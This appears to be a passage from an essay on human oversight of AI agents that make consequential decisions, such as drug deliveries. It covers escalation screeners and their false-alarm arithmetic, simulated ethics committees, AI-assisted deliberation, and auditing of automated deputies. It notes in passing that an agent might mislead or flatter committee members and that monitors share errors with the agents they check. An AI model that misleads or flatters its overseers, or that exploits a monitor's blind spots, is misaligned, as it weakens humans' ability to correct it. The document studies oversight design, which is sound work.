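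Other schemes vary the level of review with how risky or reversible an action is. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person for a yes or no, or hand the action back so that the person can change the details. Handing it back works better for a dilemma, because the pharmacist could book a later van instead of only approving or refusing the diversion. Some schemes also relax review as an agent builds a good record. This is reasonable for routine work, but 10,000 correct deliveries are weak evidence about what the agent will do when two hospitals need the same drug.

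### Why most escalations would be false alarms

When dilemmas are rare, even an accurate screener mostly sends the committee cases it doesn't need to see. The fifty agents carry out 50,000 actions a week. If 50 of those actions need the committee, a screener that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, the same false alarm rate as auto mode, would send the committee 45 actions it needs to see and about 200 it doesn't.

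| | Needs the committee | Doesn't need the committee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 45 | 200 | 245 |
| Not escalated | 5 | 49,750 | 49,755 |
| Total | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 |

A committee that can decide ten cases a week receives 245, and only 18% of them are real dilemmas. If it picked ten at random, it would decide fewer than two real dilemmas a week on average.

A human deputy who spent ten minutes on each of the 245 escalations could sort them in about 41 hours, which is a full-time job. More than four in five would be false alarms, so the deputy might well come to expect false alarms and start approving by habit. Even perfect sorting would leave 45 real cases for a committee that can decide ten. If precedent settled 80% of those, nine would remain, and the committee could barely keep up.

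A stricter screener would help, but for half of its escalations to be real, it could wrongly flag only 0.09% of the actions that involve no dilemma, less than a quarter of auto mode's rate. Stricter screening also misses more real dilemmas. If auto mode's two stages performed on dilemmas as they do on overeager actions, the first stage alone would escalate about 47 of the 50 real dilemmas each week, along with 4,250 false alarms. Adding the second stage would reduce the false alarms to about 200, but only about 42 real dilemmas would reach the committee.

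OpenAI made a similar trade for an AI system that reviews code. It accepted that the system would find somewhat fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass tools that raise too many. That makes sense for software faults that someone can fix later. For irreversible actions, such as giving a patient the last dose, it would be better to accept more false alarms. An organization can set a different threshold for each kind of action.

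The 90% in this example is an assumption and is probably too high. Developers have measured how well screeners detect dangerous or unauthorized actions, but a dilemma can be a choice between two safe, authorized actions that each let somebody down.

### Predicting the committee's ruling

A committee's ruling depends on its members and the papers they read, so software could in principle learn to predict it. If the predictions were good enough, the agent could get an answer within seconds at any hour, and the members would meet only when a prediction was uncertain or to check that the software was still accurate. Another argument for this approach is that the agent would have no members to mislead or flatter when software predicted the ruling.

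The system closest to this idea imitates research ethics boards. *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on about 41,000 questions and answers drawn from ethics books, papers and regulations. The system has one mode for expedited review and another for full-board review.

For expedited review, Mirror turns regulations into a list of specific rules, selects every rule that might apply to a study and searches the application for evidence about each. Ding and colleagues tested it on 100 real applications in which experts had marked the rules that were broken. Mirror found 94% of these violations, and 76% of the violations it reported matched the experts' findings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 15% by itself and 63% with Mirror's rules and search. The model that Mirror is built on found 55% with the same help but without the ethics training. Both the rules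 and the training therefore seem to matter. Most of the applications were for fairly standard life-science studies, so the results may not carry over to riskier research.

The full-board mode simulates six board members with different expertise, a secretary and the researcher seeking approval. Each member lists concerns and raises them with the researcher, and the secretary reports what remains unresolved. Ding and colleagues tested this on ten invented applications with problems that no rule covers. They acknowledge that "no ground-truth labels exist" for such cases, so experts compared the reports and gave their opinions.

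In a family study of an inherited disease, Mirror flagged that genetic tests might reveal that a man is not a child's biological father, and that the application had no plan for telling the family. GPT-4.1 and another model flagged only the usual concerns about consent and privacy. A real committee would want to know about that gap. But a real researcher might have resolved the point in a sentence, which the simulated researcher could not do because its answers were limited to what was in the application. It is also unclear how much the simulated debate contributed, because Ding and colleagues describe the other models as single reviewers in one place and as working in the same committee set-up in another.

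### A simulated committee with two members changed

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) uses a simulated committee called ADEPT to study how a committee's membership affects its decision. In the scenario, an English health authority has 32 ventilators for 58 patients and must choose one of four rules for allocating them. Six personas, all played by the same OpenAI model with different instructions, make opening statements, reply to one another and vote in secret.

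Zohny ran the debate twice, with the same four personas and two others each time. The other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist in the first debate, and a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser in the second. Both panels voted four to two to rank patients by their chance of survival and break ties with a weighted lottery.

| Persona | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
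| Intensive-care nurse | Move ventilators to patients with better chances | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Move ventilators to patients with better chances | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | Never move a ventilator to help someone else |

Three of the four personas changed their votes, although Zohny writes in the summary that all four changed their final positions. In the second debate, the legal adviser argued that English law did not support taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, and the nurse and the consequentialist then voted against doing so.

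Zohny ran each panel once, using a setting that lets the model's answers vary, so the same six personas might vote differently on a second run. The new members may therefore not have caused the changes. Twenty runs of each panel would help to separate the two explanations. The consequentialist's arithmetic is another reason for doubt, because its estimates changed between debates although the facts of the scenario did not. In the first debate, this persona claimed that moving ventilators would save six to nine more people, but in the second it put the loss from not moving them at under 2% of survivors. Those figures are hard to reconcile for 58 patients.

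Zohny judges ADEPT by whether it brings out a range of reasons, leaves a record that people can follow and responds to changes in membership. He did not measure its accuracy. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, he reports that personas sometimes cited studies that do not exist, and that the debates leave out the hierarchy and emotion of a real meeting. He calls ADEPT a laboratory and says it is "not designed to be an oracle". A committee could use it before a meeting to find objections that its own members might not raise.

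### Objections to acting on a prediction

The obvious test is to seal the software's prediction about each new dilemma before the committee meets and compare it with the ruling afterwards. Because committees disagree with one another, a second panel should decide the same cases as a baseline. If the two panels agree on 80% of cases, software that also agrees with the committee on 80% predicts the committee's rulings as well as the second panel does.

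Such a test covers only dilemmas that have already come up. Like a precedent library, a predictor could do well for a year on disputes about scarce drugs and then fail to detect the first case of a new kind. If the predictor succeeded, the committee would also meet less often and produce fewer rulings for it to learn from or be compared with. The committee's members and their values also change, and weak evidence from ADEPT's debates suggests that replacing two of six members can change how the others vote.

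The agent and the predictor may also make the same mistakes. If each errs on 10% of dilemmas and their errors are independent, both err on only 1%. If they run on the same model and fail on the same cases, both err on 10%, and the second opinion adds nothing. Using a different model is technically easy. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for programming agents, ran auto mode's rules on an OpenAI model instead of one of Anthropic's. But a different model would still miss a fact that the agent left out of its description, and models from different companies probably share some errors because they learn from much of the same text.

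Accuracy alone would not make a prediction legitimate. The clinic that loses its doses could not ask the committee for its reasons, because the committee never considered the case. This objection is weaker if the members decide in advance which cases the software may settle, take responsibility for the results, and hear appeals while mistakes can still be corrected.

Predicting what the committee would want may be most useful as a fallback when a hold expires and nobody has answered. Acting on that prediction could well be better than the delivery system's default, as long as the committee still reviews the case afterwards.

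### Helping the committee decide faster

The best-known test of AI assistance for group decisions is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants first write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another predicts which of them the participants would endorse. The participants then criticize the result, and the machine revises it. Unlike the predictors above, it leaves the final judgement to the participants.

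*The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a review of AI in public decision-making, reports that the experiment took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those written by human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), slightly more than 56% preferred the machine's version, and the revised statements took account of minority views. The result is old for language model research, and a newer model might write better statements. But the experiment measured which text people liked, and writing a popular statement about childcare policy is a different task from making a sound decision about who gets a drug.

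A drafting tool saves only part of a committee's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator, while participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Even so, if a drafting tool saved one of the four hours the committee spends on each case, the committee could decide about 13 cases a week instead of ten. With 9.5 cases arriving each week, the average wait would fall from two weeks to about two days.

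*Habermolt* goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Human attention would no longer be the limit, but the AI would again be predicting what people would say instead of assisting them, so the same objections to prediction would apply.

Critics also question whether the Habermas Machine should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards it. A committee using the machine could end up with a compromise that everyone accepts but that doesn't help anyone. For example, giving ten doses each to the clinic and the hospital might win the highest predicted endorsement, even if ten are too few to treat either group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), however, suggests that the machine could also state what a group agrees on and where it still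 differs. If all five members agree that the hospital's need is genuine and disagree only about breaking the contract, they can spend the meeting on the contract.

Later work has mostly added theory, criticism and new designs. There seems to be no trial in which a committee with real authority used such a tool against a deadline. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Committee members are appointed rather than recruited from the public, so they may accept AI facilitation more readily than the clinics and patients bound by their rulings.

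### Who checks the deputy

The usual check on a deputy is a random audit. If 1% of a deputy's decisions are wrong, an audit of 300 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one error, because the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An audit that finds no errors is good evidence that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, but a screener that handles 50,000 actions a week could still make nearly 500 wrong decisions in that time.

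The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. In the study where programmers fixed only 39% of an agent's silent defects, they had several minutes for each task. Auditors who recognized errors at that rate would need to examine about 770 decisions to have the same 95% chance of noticing an error.

Random audits are much worse at finding errors that are rare and severe. In the example above, the screener misses five dilemmas a week among the 49,755 actions it lets through. An audit of 300 of those actions has a 3% chance of including any of the five. On average, the auditors would find one every 33 weeks, by which time the agents would have settled more than 160 dilemmas without telling anyone. For a 95% chance of finding at least one in a given week, the auditors would have to examine about 22,400 actions, or 45% of the total. An audit also counts errors regardless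 of severity, so a screener with an error rate of 0.01% could pass even if each error denied a patient a treatment.

As with cases settled by precedent, it is better to audit the actions where an error would do the most harm. If only 500 of the week's actions are irreversible and the five missed dilemmas are among them, an audit of 300 of them would include three of the five on average. The organization could also audit actions that the screener nearly escalated, or those on which two different models disagree. All of these methods depend on a guess about where the errors are, so they would miss a dilemma that looks like a routine, reversible change of address.

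One advantage of software over a human deputy is that people can test it on as many invented cases as they like without tiring it. A committee could run the screener on 1,000 made-up dilemmas in an afternoon and get a fairly precise miss rate, but that rate would cover only the kinds of dilemma the committee thought of.

### How a committee comes to rubber-stamp its deputy

Suppose the deputy sends ten cases a week, each with a recommended ruling, and members who read every file carefully agree with 95% of the recommendations. They disagree roughly once every two weeks. Before long, a busy member will read the recommendation first and open the file only if something looks odd. Most weeks this produces the same rulings in much less time. The rate of agreement rises towards 100%, so the deputy appears to have improved.

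Each layer of delegation also makes the original facts harder to see. Claude Code has a version of this problem when one agent hands part of its work to another. The second agent takes its instructions from the first, so every task looks as though the user had authorized it. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. A committee sits at the end of a longer chain, in which the agent describes the case, the screener flags it and the deputy summarizes it. By then, the agent's guess that the clinic can wait three days may read like an established fact, though a member could check it in five minutes by phoning the clinic.

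The committee can measure how much it defers to the deputy by withholding the deputy's recommendation in a random quarter of cases. At ten cases a week, a year gives 130 cases without a recommendation and 390 with one. If members depart from the deputy's view in 20% of cases without a recommendation but only 4% of cases with one, the recommendations are changing about 16 rulings in every 100. This would not prove that members judge better without help, since the deputy may have noticed something they missed. A separate panel with ample time could test that by deciding a sample of the disputed cases again.
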